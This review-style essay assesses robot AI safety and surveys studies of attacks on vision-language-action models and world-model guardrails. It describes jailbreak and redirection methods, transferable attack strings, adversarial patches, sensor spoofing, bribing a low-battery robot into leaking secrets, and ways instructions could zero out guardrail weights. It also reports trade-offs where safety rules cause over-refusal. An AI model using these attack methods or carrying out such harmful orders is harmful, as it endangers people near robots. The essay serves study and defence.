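Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot usually wants forbidden text, so harmful content has to appear somewhere in the exchange, even if disguised. An order to a VLA can contain nothing harmful and still cause harm because of the situation, as with the order to move forward near a cliff. An attacker who wants to burn a cat asleep on the stove can order the robot to turn on the stove without giving the reason. The redirection attack uses only a harmless order with a typing error.

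Karne and Balaji ran three text filters on their kitchen requests to measure how much of this harm the filters miss. The filters flagged 92 to 98 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose but at most 6 percent of those that only implied one, although human readers recognised the intent in 82 percent of the implied cases. In 87 to 95 percent of the runs with implied harm, π0.5 completed the task with no alarm raised. Making the filters more sensitive helped, but bringing most of these rates below 50 percent meant also flagging about a tenth of harmless robot instructions.

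### Does robot training preserve refusals?

The VLAs in these studies output only movements, so they can't refuse in words, but they could refuse by staying still. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. Each dangerous task was paired with a safe one that required the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray instead of on a cooktop. If a robot does the safe task but not the dangerous one, lack of skill probably isn't the reason.

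Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks only and compared an early version of each with the final one. The early versions rarely completed either the safe tasks or the dangerous ones. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. The final π0 completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the dangerous ones. On a real arm, the figures were 46 and 40 percent.

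π0's slightly lower completion rate on dangerous tasks than on safe ones probably reflects clumsiness rather than caution. Chen and colleagues found that the robot reached the point just before the harm became irreversible in 61 percent of the dangerous trials, so many of its failures came from fumbling at the end. Adding demonstrations of refusal cut dangerous completions on the real arm to 0.4 percent, so training on movements did not prevent the model from learning to refuse.

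These results show that the trained VLAs don't refuse, but not whether robot training caused this, because Chen and colleagues did not put the same requests to the VLMs the VLAs were built from. A robot interface can suppress refusals without robot training. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, refused every harmful request in text and none on a real robot.

Karne and Balaji came closer to a before-and-after comparison. They followed two families of models from language model to VLM to VLA and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The probes were almost perfect on the language models and the VLMs. For requests that only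 implied harm, the score fell by 0.27 from the VLM to OpenVLA-OFT and by 0.20 from the VLM to π0.5. For openly harmful requests, it fell by 0.14 and 0.03, respectively.

Robot training apparently made the harm in a request harder to detect in the model's activity, especially when the request only hinted at it. The information may still be there in a form that a simple probe misses. A classifier that only counted words also scored at least 0.97, so the probes on the earlier models may have picked up vocabulary more than intent. A model can also represent harm without refusing. Some vision-language models recognised a disguised object and complied anyway.

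### Does it help if the model reasons first?

Some VLAs write out a short plan before they move. Stating the goal this way might help a model detect that something is wrong. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam tested this idea in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (July 2026) on OpenVLA-OFT, which does not reason; DeepThinkVLA, which reasons in text; and RD-VLA, which repeats an internal calculation that people cannot read. They disturbed the images, the reasoning and the movements but not the instruction, so their results bear only indirectly on manipulation through language.

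With heavy noise in the images, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 89 percent of the time, DeepThinkVLA 93 percent and RD-VLA 15 percent. Switching off DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning made no detectable difference (1.5 points), so the reasoning doesn't seem to have protected it. RD-VLA amplified disturbances equally whether it repeated its calculation 8 or 12 times, so too much repetition didn't cause its weakness. The experiment tested only one model of each type, so it can't separate the effect of the kind of reasoning from the effects of size, training data and design.

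Trinh and colleagues also changed the object named in DeepThinkVLA's plan. This lowered the model's success by only 8 points, so the arm evidently does not depend much on the plan's content. A monitor can still read the plan, and a check that compared it with the instruction caught this change almost every time. But when the attacker added the correct object's name back to the corrupted plan, the check did no better than chance.

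Wu and colleagues did alter the instruction, and the six models they tested included two reasoning VLAs. DeepThinkVLA lost 25 points and InternVLA-M1 lost 20, while the other four models lost between 15 and 27. These results show no sign that reasoning protected the models, although each figure comes from about 60 trials.

### Has more sensorimotor training meant more robustness?

So far, robot training has made models better at carrying out instructions but not visibly better at resisting bad ones. In the redirection study, π0.5 and GR00T-N1 completed about 94 percent of their ordinary tasks and were the easiest to redirect, with attacks succeeding at least 97 percent of the time. Octo completed only 75 percent of its tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 89 percent of the time. VLA-0 was an exception, as skilled as π0.5 but the hardest to redirect, with attacks succeeding 83 percent of the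 time. These models differ in size, data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on action.

The π models allow a tighter comparison because π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 were all built on the same VLM, PaliGemma. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's attention followed an object's name to the object's new position. PaliGemma's attention did. π0 and π0-FAST lost this ability after large-scale robot training, but π0.5, whose training also included web data, kept it. Training on action can therefore weaken the connection between a word and the visible object it names, contrary to what one would expect from the embodied view. But the three models also differ in their robot data, and the test measured attention rather than resistance to an attacker.

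*HazardArena* keeps more factors constant than the other studies because it compares early and late versions of the same network, trained on the same demonstrations. The later versions did more harm when asked, but they were also more skilled, and nobody tried to deceive or pressure them.

None of these studies tests verbal attacks on models that have the same size and training data and differ only in whether they learned to act. An experiment could train two copies of one VLM on the same robot recordings, one to predict the movements and the other to describe them, and then give both the same false statements about what is on the table.

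## Do physical limits and bodily feedback stop bad instructions?

Even if training on movement doesn't teach a robot to refuse, its body may hinder an attacker. The kitchen robot's arm may not reach the pan, its grip may slip, or a sensor may detect that a motor is overheating. A guest can't change these conditions by talking, but they protect people only if they are related to the harm.

### What a robot can do and what it should do

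A language model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan to prevent such suggestions. Their robot had a menu of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". Before every step, SayCan gives each skill a score:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = p(\ell_\pi \mid i) \times p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi).$$

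Here $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $i$ is the user's instruction and $s$ is the present state of the robot and the room. The first factor is the language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be as the next step. The second is the skill's affordance, the chance that this robot would complete it in this situation, which comes from a separate network that Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. SayCan carries out the skill with the highest score, then scores all the options again, and repeats until the best option is to finish.

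On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct series of steps 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when the language model alone chose from the menu. The gap was largest (64 percent against 18 percent) for instructions that depended on the current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it.

The user's instruction appears only in the first factor. If a guest says there is an apple on an empty table, "pick up the apple" may seem useful, but its chance of success stays low because no apple is in view. Affordances therefore give some protection against false claims about what is there, even if the language model doesn't detect them.

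They don't give the same protection against harmful orders. Suppose an attacker wants the robot to burn a guest, and the language model goes along with it. With made-up numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Possible next step | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the hot pan on the counter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hand over the hot pan in a locked oven | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
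| Put the hot pan in the sink | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The robot hands over the pan on the counter, because SayCan has ruled out only the step that would have failed anyway. Its estimate of whether a step will succeed was not trained to penalise harm. Ahn and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when human raters agreed that the robot had carried out a command, and 0 otherwise. They were trying to make a useful robot, and none of their seven types of test instruction was about harmful requests.

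A low chance of success may also be temporary. If the pan is on a stove across the room, "pick up the pan" scores badly at first and "go to the stove" scores well. Once the robot reaches the stove, picking up the pan becomes likely to succeed. SayCan finds a sponge before picking it up in the same way. Distance therefore delays a harmful order but doesn't stop it.

A permanent limit is more reliable. A robot without a gripper can't hand anyone a pan, and one whose list of skills doesn't include "throw" can't choose to throw it. But the cook wants the robot to hand things over, and the movement is the same whether the pan is hot or cold, so removing that skill would stop the robot's legitimate work as well as the attack.

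### How often do harmful plans fail to run?

A robot can also accept a harmful order and then write a plan that doesn't work. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *POEX*, measured how often this happens. In the 2025 revision of their study, they gave 20 models 150 harmful instructions and had them write plans for a robot arm. They counted how often a model accepted the instruction, and how often it produced a harmful plan that the robot could execute. An earlier version of *POEX* had tested 19 models on 136 instructions. Averaged over the models, the results were:

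| Test | Harmful instructions accepted | Executable harmful plans | Harmless tasks planned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 81% | 42% | 69% |
| 2025 revision | 88% | 76% | 91% |
| 2025 revision, with written safety rules | 39% | 31% | 79% |

In the earlier version, about half of the accepted instructions led to nothing the robot could execute. In the revision, the figure was about 13 percent, which is an upper limit on failed plans because it includes cases where the model quietly substituted a harmless plan.

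Typical failures were calls to functions that didn't exist and steps in the wrong order, such as closing the gripper before reaching the object. These are planning mistakes, and the models made them on harmless tasks too. Better planning helps attackers as well as operators, but it may not explain the whole change, because the two versions used different models and instructions.

Written safety rules did much more than bad planning to reduce harmful plans that the robot could carry out, but they sometimes made the robot less useful. GPT-4o accepted no harmful instructions under these rules, but its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 97 to 14 percent.

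The need for an executable plan makes an attacker's job harder. Lu and colleagues took an existing chatbot attack, which searches for text to add to the request, and tried it on three small open models that had the safety rules. The models accepted 77 percent of the harmful instructions on average, but only 42 percent led to executable harmful plans. The team then designed an attack that also checks whether the plan would run, as RoboPAIR does. With this attack, the models accepted slightly fewer instructions (71 percent), but 60 percent led to executable harmful plans.

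The search requires access to a model's internals, but the strings it found also worked on models the attacker couldn't inspect. On GPT-4-turbo, plain requests produced an executable harmful plan 9 percent of the time. The rate was 53 percent when the team tried the strings found on all three small models and counted a success if any of them worked.

Lu and colleagues suspect that some of the plans produced by the older attack failed because the model's remaining caution impaired its reasoning. If so, safety training caused those failures, rather than the robot's physical limits.

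The team also used GPT-4-turbo to control a robot arm and a humanoid robot, giving each robot six harmful instructions ten times. The arm completed 55 percent of these trials and the humanoid 72 percent. Breaking a vase succeeded 8 times out of 10 on the arm and every time on the humanoid, while a task with a knife succeeded twice on the arm and 5 times on the humanoid. Most failures were mechanical, such as failing to grip an object or misjudging where it was. The robots' physical limits prevented some of the harm in these trials, but the same clumsiness would also spoil the cook's orders, and engineers are trying to get rid of it.

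### Does feedback catch a bad goal?

A robot that checks its work after each step can correct some mistakes as it goes. SayCan assessed whether its next step was feasible, but its language model received no feedback on whether the last one had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this feedback. After the robot attempts a step, a detector reports in words whether it succeeded. Other components, or people, can list the objects in view or answer the language model's questions. All of this text is added to the model's prompt before it chooses the next step.

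On a real tabletop, a planner that received a list of objects only at the start completed 20 percent of its tasks. When it received an updated list and a success report after every step, it completed 90 percent. In a kitchen where people deliberately disrupted the robot, SayCan failed all its drawer tasks and all the tasks that required it to carry things around. With feedback, it completed 44 percent of the drawer tasks and 75 percent of the carrying tasks. In one example, the robot failed to lift a block, received a hint that the block was too heavy, and looked for a lighter one.

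This is the kind of self-correction we would expect if the argument from contact with the world were right. But the success detector reports only whether the robot completed its step. If the step was to hand the guest the hot pan, it reports success once the guest is holding the pan. If the robot drops the pan on the way, the detector reports failure, and the planner may try again.

Feedback can therefore help an attacker. Most of the failures in Lu and colleagues' real-robot trials were of a kind that a second attempt might fix. If every attempt had an independent 55 percent chance of success, one retry would raise the total to

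$$1 - (1 - 0.55)^2 \approx 80\%.$$

In practice, the gain would be smaller if the robot kept failing for the same reason or if its first attempt broke the object.

The feedback also reaches the planner through the same prompt as the instructions. Huang and colleagues found that the planner could switch tasks when a person changed the goal halfway through, and that it stopped when someone said "please stop". Both abilities would be useful to an operator, but also to a guest who wanted to redirect the robot. Huang and colleagues list feedback on the safety and ethics of a plan as future work.

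Newer systems inspect their own failures in more detail. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews coding agents that write a program for a robot, run it, look at images from before and after each action, and repair the program. One of these systems, ASPIRE, keeps a detailed record of each run and a library of earlier repairs, which together raised its success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 14 to 62 percent.

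These systems still have trouble recognising failure. Li and colleagues report a test of 13 failure detectors built on vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. If it were equally accurate on both, it would miss 23 percent of failures. In about a quarter of a different system's failed runs, a success test contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction hadn't mentioned.

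Even a perfect detector of this kind would only show whether the robot had achieved its goal. To catch a bad goal, a system has to evaluate the goal itself, as the separate reviewing model did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

### Why harmless words can produce harmful movement

A harmless-sounding order can be dangerous because of where it is carried out, like the order to move forward near a cliff, or because of the movement it requires. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order to grasp a fragile glass quickly. The order makes sense, but friction may be too weak to hold the glass at the acceleration required, so the glass slips and breaks.

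Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way robots divide up their work. In slightly simplified form, they describe three separate choices:

$$g^* = \arg\max_g U(g \mid x), \qquad \tau^* = \arg\min_\tau J_{\text{plan}}(\tau \mid g^*, \hat{s}), \qquad u^* = \arg\min_u J_{\text{control}}(u \mid \tau^*, \hat{s}).$$

The language model picks the goal $g^*$ that best fits the instruction and its context, $x$. A motion planner then finds the path $\tau^*$ with the lowest cost, such as the shortest one, given its estimate $\hat{s}$ of the current state. The controller picks the motor commands $u^*$ that follow the path most closely. Each component can meet its own objective and the resulting motion can still hurt someone, because those objectives rarely include minimising physical risk.

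Information also gets lost between components. The cook might tell the kitchen robot to move the pan slowly because it is hot. The language model may take the heat into account, but the controller receives only a path. If someone bumps the arm, the controller lacks the information that the pan is hot, which makes even a small deviation matter more.

Engineers can give the controller hard limits on speed, force or distance from obstacles that no verbal instruction can change. These limits can prevent a collision, but the arm can still carry out a harmful order while staying within all of them, such as putting the hot pan in the guest's hand. Ma and colleagues conclude that safety at the control level can't correct a mistaken goal. Their paper combines the results of many other studies and includes no new experiment, so it is more useful for understanding how these failures happen than for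 estimating how often they do.

### Does the warning come before the harm?

Feedback prevents harm only if it arrives early enough for the robot to stop:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

If the arm moves at half a metre per second towards a hand 10 centimetres away, it will make contact in 0.2 seconds. A success detector that reports at the end of a five-second step is far too late to prevent this. A force sensor reacts only when the arm touches something, which may be soon enough to soften a bump but not to prevent a cut from a knife.

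Detectors have other sources of delay. According to Ma and colleagues, a robot may mistake signs of a fault for an ordinary change in the load it carries. Force readings are noisy, and the boundary between normal and abnormal contact is often unclear, so a detector sensitive enough to react early also raises false alarms that interrupt legitimate work.

Liu and colleagues point out that a small error in one movement changes what the robot observes next, which can make the following error larger. They also note that defences on a moving robot must work within strict time limits, which makes slow but thorough checks harder to use.

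A late warning is still useful if the robot can undo what it did. A robot that notices a banana in the wrong basket can move it. But if it hands the guest the hot pan, the first clear sign of trouble might be the guest crying out. To get a warning in time, the robot would have to know the pan's temperature beforehand or predict that handing it over would hurt the guest.

### Can a need resist pressure?

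Under the theory of internal embodiment, restraint could instead come from the robot's concern for its own condition. But the harm in Lu and colleagues' instructions, like a burn to the guest's hand, may not affect that condition, since a robot can break a vase or pour tea over a table without overloading a motor.

A robot can use its battery gauge to detect a lie about its battery, but an offer is harder to resist because it may be genuine. In its Butter-Bench test (2025), the company Andon Labs offered a robot with a failing battery a charger in return for confidential information. An accurate gauge would confirm that the robot needed the charger.

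A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a robot accepts an offer when

$$n(b) \times v > c,$$

where $v$ is the basic value of a charge, $n(b)$ is a need that grows as the battery level $b$ falls, and $c$ is the cost the robot assigns to revealing the information. Let $v$ be 10 and $c$ be 20. With a full battery, the need might be 0.5, so the offer is worth 5 and the robot refuses. With an almost empty one, the need might be 3, the offer is worth 30, and the robot accepts. The information is just as confidential as before, and the attacker hasn't had to find better words.

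An attacker with access to the room could also create the need, for example by blocking the charging station and waiting. An engineer could prevent this by making confidentiality a fixed rule that no need can outweigh. The protection would then come from the rule, which would work equally well in a robot with no needs.

Experimenters also can't easily tell whether a robot gave in because of its need. To a language model controlling a robot, a low battery may be just another line of text. The model might reveal a secret because it is playing the part of a desperate machine, or because it would have told anyone who asked. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to make the same offer to a robot with a full battery, and ask a robot with a low battery for the secret without offering anything.

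Uncertainty seems a more useful signal than a low battery, because it can prompt the robot to check the pan. Ma and colleagues cite an argument that robots should pass uncertainty from perception to planning and control, so that they slow down or look again when it is high.

However, a robot that checks by asking a person may get a false answer. Inner Monologue's planner could ask a person about the scene. If the kitchen robot asks, "Is this pan hot?", the person standing closest may be the guest who wants the pan, who could lie. Looking for steam or using a thermometer would be safer, if the robot can trust its sensors.

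### Forging the body's own signals

Attackers can forge sensor readings as well as sentences. Ma and colleagues review attacks in which fake satellite signals mislead a vehicle's navigation, and others in which sound waves make a motion sensor register movement that isn't happening. These attacks don't use language, but they matter here because the case for bodily feedback assumes that a robot's own signals are harder to corrupt than what people tell it.

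Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a VLA has to find the robot's arm in the camera image before it can plan a movement. They designed a printed-style patch that makes the model pay less attention to the real arm and treat the patch as the arm, so it plans its movement from the wrong starting point.

Fu and colleagues designed the patch using one model and tested it on 12 others whose internals the attacker couldn't see. Tasks failed 64 percent of the time on average, compared with roughly 18 to 21 percent for the best earlier attacks. The patch only makes the robot fail and doesn't steer it towards a goal the attacker has chosen, so it is better suited to sabotage than to making the robot hand over the pan.

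Part of the attack exploits the model's links between words and the appearance of the things they name, which are one part of sensorimotor grounding. Fu and colleagues made the patch resemble the model's internal representations of words such as "robot" and "arm", as well as the look of the real arm.

Sensors in the robot's joints could expose this trick, since they measure where the arm is without using the camera. But these models, as Fu and colleagues describe them, receive only an image and an instruction, so they have no second measurement to compare. If they also received joint readings, an attacker would have to forge two signals that agree. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 58 attacks and 61 defences, found that researchers have given comparatively little attention to protecting a robot's record of its own state and surroundings.

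## Does predicting the consequences of an action help?

The kitchen robot could avoid burning a guest if it predicted the burn before handing over the hot pan. SayCan's affordance scores estimate only whether a step will succeed, whereas a world model predicts the state of the room after the step, including where the pan and the guest's hand will be.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, wants to build AI systems around models that predict the consequences of actions. His argument is about safety in general, but by the same reasoning, a robot might be able to foresee harm and avoid it however an attacker worded the request.

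### LeCun's case for safety by design

Developers usually make language models safe by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of good answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun objects that people can ask endless questions, so some will always fall outside the training. He is explaining why models sometimes produce nonsense, but the objection also applies to jailbreaks, since attackers look for requests that the safety training missed.

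In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a system that would learn from video and other sensory data how the world changes. It would use this knowledge to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions that minimize a cost function. In his Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he adds fixed "guardrail objectives" to that function and concludes that they can make such systems safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

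LeCun still held this view in April 2026, when he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*). In October he called recent incidents with rogue AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A better sandbox would contain an agent with or without a world model, so that remark doesn't support world models in particular.

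### How the robot would choose a plan

Perception turns the sensor readings into a representation of the current state, $s_0$. A part called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and a cost module scores the result. The actor then searches for a sequence with a lower score. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions of the best sequence before it looks again and makes a new plan. With the guardrails from the 2024 slides, the choice is

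$$a^*_{0:T-1} = \arg\min_{a_{0:T-1}} \left[ C_{\text{task}}(s_T, g) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t) \right], \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

$C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal $g$, which comes from the instruction. $C_{\text{guard}}$, which engineers set in advance, measures the danger in each predicted state along the way.

Suppose the cook tells the kitchen robot to take the hot pan to the sink. The short route takes 2 seconds but passes through the space where a guest is standing. The long route goes around the table and takes 5 seconds. Each route's penalty is its time in seconds, plus 100 from the guardrail for every predicted state in which the hot pan is within half a metre of a person. The short route includes two such states.

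| Situation | Cost of the short route | Cost of the long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 2 + 200 = 202 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Long |
| "Hurry", which makes time 10 times as costly | 20 + 200 = 220 | 50 + 0 = 50 | Long |
| Extreme urgency, which makes time 100 times as costly | 200 + 200 = 400 | 500 + 0 = 500 | Short |
| Ordinary instruction, but perception labels the guest a mannequin | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Short |

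The order to hurry changes the task cost and leaves the guardrail in force, as LeCun intends. But the guardrail is one term in a sum, so a large enough task cost can outweigh it. Engineers could prevent this by capping the task cost or by ruling out every plan that breaks the guardrail. The robot would then need a safe alternative, such as waiting, when both routes are blocked.

Mistaking a guest for a mannequin is a harder error to deal with, because the guardrail still penalises bringing a hot pan near a person, but the predicted states no longer contain one. A sign around the guest's neck might cause this error, just as a sign made a drone treat a debris-covered roof as safe.

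For the guardrail to stop a manipulator, four things have to be true:

- The world model predicts the outcome accurately.
- Perception represents the current state correctly.
- The guardrail assigns a high cost to the harm in question.
- Language has no way to change any of these.

### Errors in the world model

*When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that an optimistic world model may predict a harmless outcome for an unsafe action, which delays intervention just when it is necessary.

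Searching for the best plan makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the world model mistakes 1 percent of harmful shortcuts for safe ones, and its mistakes are independent. If the actor considers 500 harmful shortcuts, the chance that at least one looks safe is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%.$$

The robot will tend to choose that shortcut because it looks both fast and safe. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that a system searching widely for plans it rates highly will find the ones it has overrated.

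LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. His best reply is that a system should also predict how reliable its predictions are, and can plan for the worst case instead of the average one. *When World Models Lie* proposes a version of this in which a robot uses its recent prediction errors to estimate a range of states it might be in, then judges an action by the worst of them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also accounts for uncertainty when a robot enters situations its training data didn't cover. A robot this cautious may also refuse safe actions in unfamiliar places.

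### When perception leaves out the danger

In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the world model predicts an abstract representation instead of every pixel. The representation leaves out details the model cannot predict, which saves computation, but it might also leave out something the guardrail needs, such as whether the pan is hot.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if a safe state and an unsafe state have the same internal representation, a safety filter must allow both or refuse both. Of the three designs the paper compares, the one with a separate encoder for safety refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

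Some current models also have trouble when people are nearby. *CF-JEPA* (2026) made a JEPA world model less sensitive to visual distractions by separating what the robot controls from what it doesn't. The method assumes that the uncontrolled part of the scene never affects the controlled part, so it would need extending to handle a person working next to the robot, such as a guest in the kitchen.

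LeCun's defenders have a good answer to the mannequin example, which is that engineers could make the guardrail apply to anything shaped like a person, whatever its label. This works because shape is easy to see and a false alarm only sends the robot on a detour around a real mannequin, which does little harm in a kitchen. This guardrail wouldn't help if someone convinced the robot that the pan was cold and the robot couldn't measure its temperature.

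### What should the guardrail penalise?

Keeping hot objects away from people is a fairly simple rule. In a more ambitious proposal, LeCun (2022) suggests penalties that work like pain and hunger, along with social drives that would make a robot find people's pain unpleasant and their praise rewarding.

Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write cost functions that would reliably make a capable system care about people. For example, a classifier trained to recognise human happiness might also give high scores to strange videos that no person would enjoy. Some of the suggested drives could also help a manipulator. If a robot found praise rewarding, someone could use flattery to influence it, much as an attacker could offer a charger to a robot with a low battery.

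LeCun compares designing objectives to writing laws, and expects developers to improve the objectives through trial and error in sandboxes. This approach is more convincing for a kitchen robot than for the very capable systems that worry Byrnes, because a kitchen has a limited number of common hazards that engineers can test for.

### How words could reach the guardrail

LeCun's architecture includes a *configurator*, which prepares the other parts for each task. It sets goals, directs perception towards whatever is relevant, and adjusts the weights in the cost. LeCun calls the basic costs immutable, but the 2022 paper combines them as

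$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s),$$

where each $IC_i$ is a fixed cost and the configurator chooses its weight $u_i$. If an instruction could lead the configurator to set the weight of the hot-pan cost to zero, the guardrail would stop working without anyone changing its definition. An instruction to look for pans could also direct perception away from people.

LeCun recognises part of this danger. He writes that complex adjustment of the basic costs could make the system's drives hard to control, including those that act as guardrails. The obvious remedy is to prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail's weight or the perception it depends on. The 2024 slides take a step in that direction by separating the guardrails from the task objective.

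But engineers also have reasons to keep guardrails adjustable. *AnySafe* (2025) lets someone tell a robot arm what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running. This is useful when hazards change, but anyone who can supply the image can also change what the robot avoids.

Even a guardrail that no one could tamper with would only limit the damage an impostor can do, because the robot would still not know whom to obey. Someone with a forged note can set the goal $g$ as easily as the operator can, and the robot will then look for the best safe way to achieve it. For example, it might refuse to burn anyone but still follow an instruction to pour the cook's soup down the sink.

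The architecture also has a faster mode, in which the robot acts directly on what it perceives, without using the world model or the costs. It learns to act this way by imitating its own earlier plans. If it learned from plans made in an empty kitchen, it might therefore carry the pan straight through a guest's space. The robot could prevent this by checking the predicted outcome of each habitual action before carrying it out.

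### Filters that foresee a spill

Several teams have built filters of this kind for real robots. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a person steered a robot arm handling an open bag of sweets. Without the filter, the person lifted the closed end of the bag too quickly and the sweets spilled. The filter used a world model to predict from camera images whether a movement would cause a spill, and slowed or corrected movements that would. The filter also worked with learned controllers.

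*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports a similar result with another filter. In 20 trials per method, starting from three arrangements of the arm and bag, the filter stopped a learned controller from behaving unsafely without hindering its task.

These experiments are the best support for LeCun's idea. The filters learned to recognise when something was about to spill, which would be hard to define with a formula. They also overrode a human operator, and they took no language input, so a manipulator could not have persuaded them with words. But nobody tried to deceive the filters through their cameras, and each one guarded against only one kind of accident.

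### Jailbreaking world action models

A *world action model* predicts future states of the scene together with the robot's movements. Many are video-generation models adapted for robots. In *JailWAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions can make such models move a robot dangerously.

The team had a language model write instructions that described dangerous movements. The target model turned each instruction into a planned movement, which they drew as a chart. A small vision-language model, trained on examples that people had checked, sorted the charts by risk. The team ran only the risky movements in a simulator, where people judged the outcome. An attack counted as successful if the robot got stuck or repeated itself endlessly (a "motion failure"), or if it swung erratically or hit something (a "catastrophic risk").

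The table shows how often robots moved unsafely with ordinary instructions, standard chatbot jailbreaks, and the new attack. The first five models ran in the RoboTwin simulator and the last two in LIBERO.

| Model | Predicts future states? | Ordinary instructions | Chatbot jailbreaks | JailWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 1.6% | 4.2% | 84.2% |
| Light-WAM | Yes | 1.6% | 11.6% | 71.2% |
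| Image-WAM | Yes | 1.1% | 10.8% | 70.2% |
| X-WAM | Yes | 0.5% | 10.3% | 23.0% |
| X-VLA | No | 2.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | Yes | 0.6% | 4.6% | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | No | 0.8% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

Predicting future states did not reliably protect these models. In RoboTwin, LingBot-VA, which predicts future states, was about as vulnerable as X-VLA, which does not. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show whether prediction helped a little or made LingBot-VA more vulnerable.

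π0.5, which makes no such predictions, had the lowest rate, but this is doubtful evidence of resistance. Karne and Balaji found that the reasons people added to their requests had no effect on π0.5, so much of the attackers' wording may have had no effect either. The attackers had also found the LIBERO instructions by attacking LingBot-VA rather than the models tested on LIBERO.

The success rates also include outcomes that hurt nobody. *JailWAM* counts a motion failure as a successful attack, even when the robot freezes instead of carrying out a dangerous order, which an operator might welcome. Every successful attack on Cosmos-Policy was a motion failure.

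Checking a robot's plan in advance can miss unsafe behaviour. When Liu and colleagues ran 100 instructions in full, 23 led to unsafe behaviour, but screening the planned movements beforehand caught only 17 of them. In most of the other six, the plan looked safe at first and became unsafe as the robot responded to new camera images. A guardrail that checked only the first plan would miss such cases, whereas LeCun's robot would keep making and checking new plans.

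### Rejecting actions because of their predicted outcomes

*SafePred* (2026) adds prediction to a computer-using agent built on a language model. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts the risks of the action. On WASP, a set of web tasks that contain prompt injections, the agent complied with its safety policy 55 percent of the time without a guardrail and 98 percent with SafePred. Defences that made no predictions reached 77 to 93 percent, so much of the gain didn't require prediction. SafePred had a larger advantage in the share of tasks completed without breaking the policy, which was 96 percent compared with 68 percent for the best alternative.

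Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found less consistent benefits. They tested four models on simulated household tasks and digital office work, with nobody attacking the agents. In one condition, a second copy of the model predicted the consequences of each action, and the system blocked actions that looked unsafe.

| Model | Office work: safety score without → with the veto | Household tasks completed safely without → with the veto |
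|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The veto improved every model's safety score in office work, but only Gemini clearly improved in the household tasks, which are closer to a kitchen robot's work. With the veto, the system also processed about three times as much text in the household tasks and six times as much in office work.

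Zhao and colleagues then replaced the predictions for Qwen in office work with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the task completion score fell by 10.5. Reversing the predictions raised the safety score even higher, to 90.1, but the completion score was only 13.7. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction may therefore come from interrupting the agent, since an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule.

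Accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. When the team tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the model's own predictions. The agent could still take unsafe actions later. Predictions also became less reliable the further ahead they went, which matters for plans that cause harm at the end.

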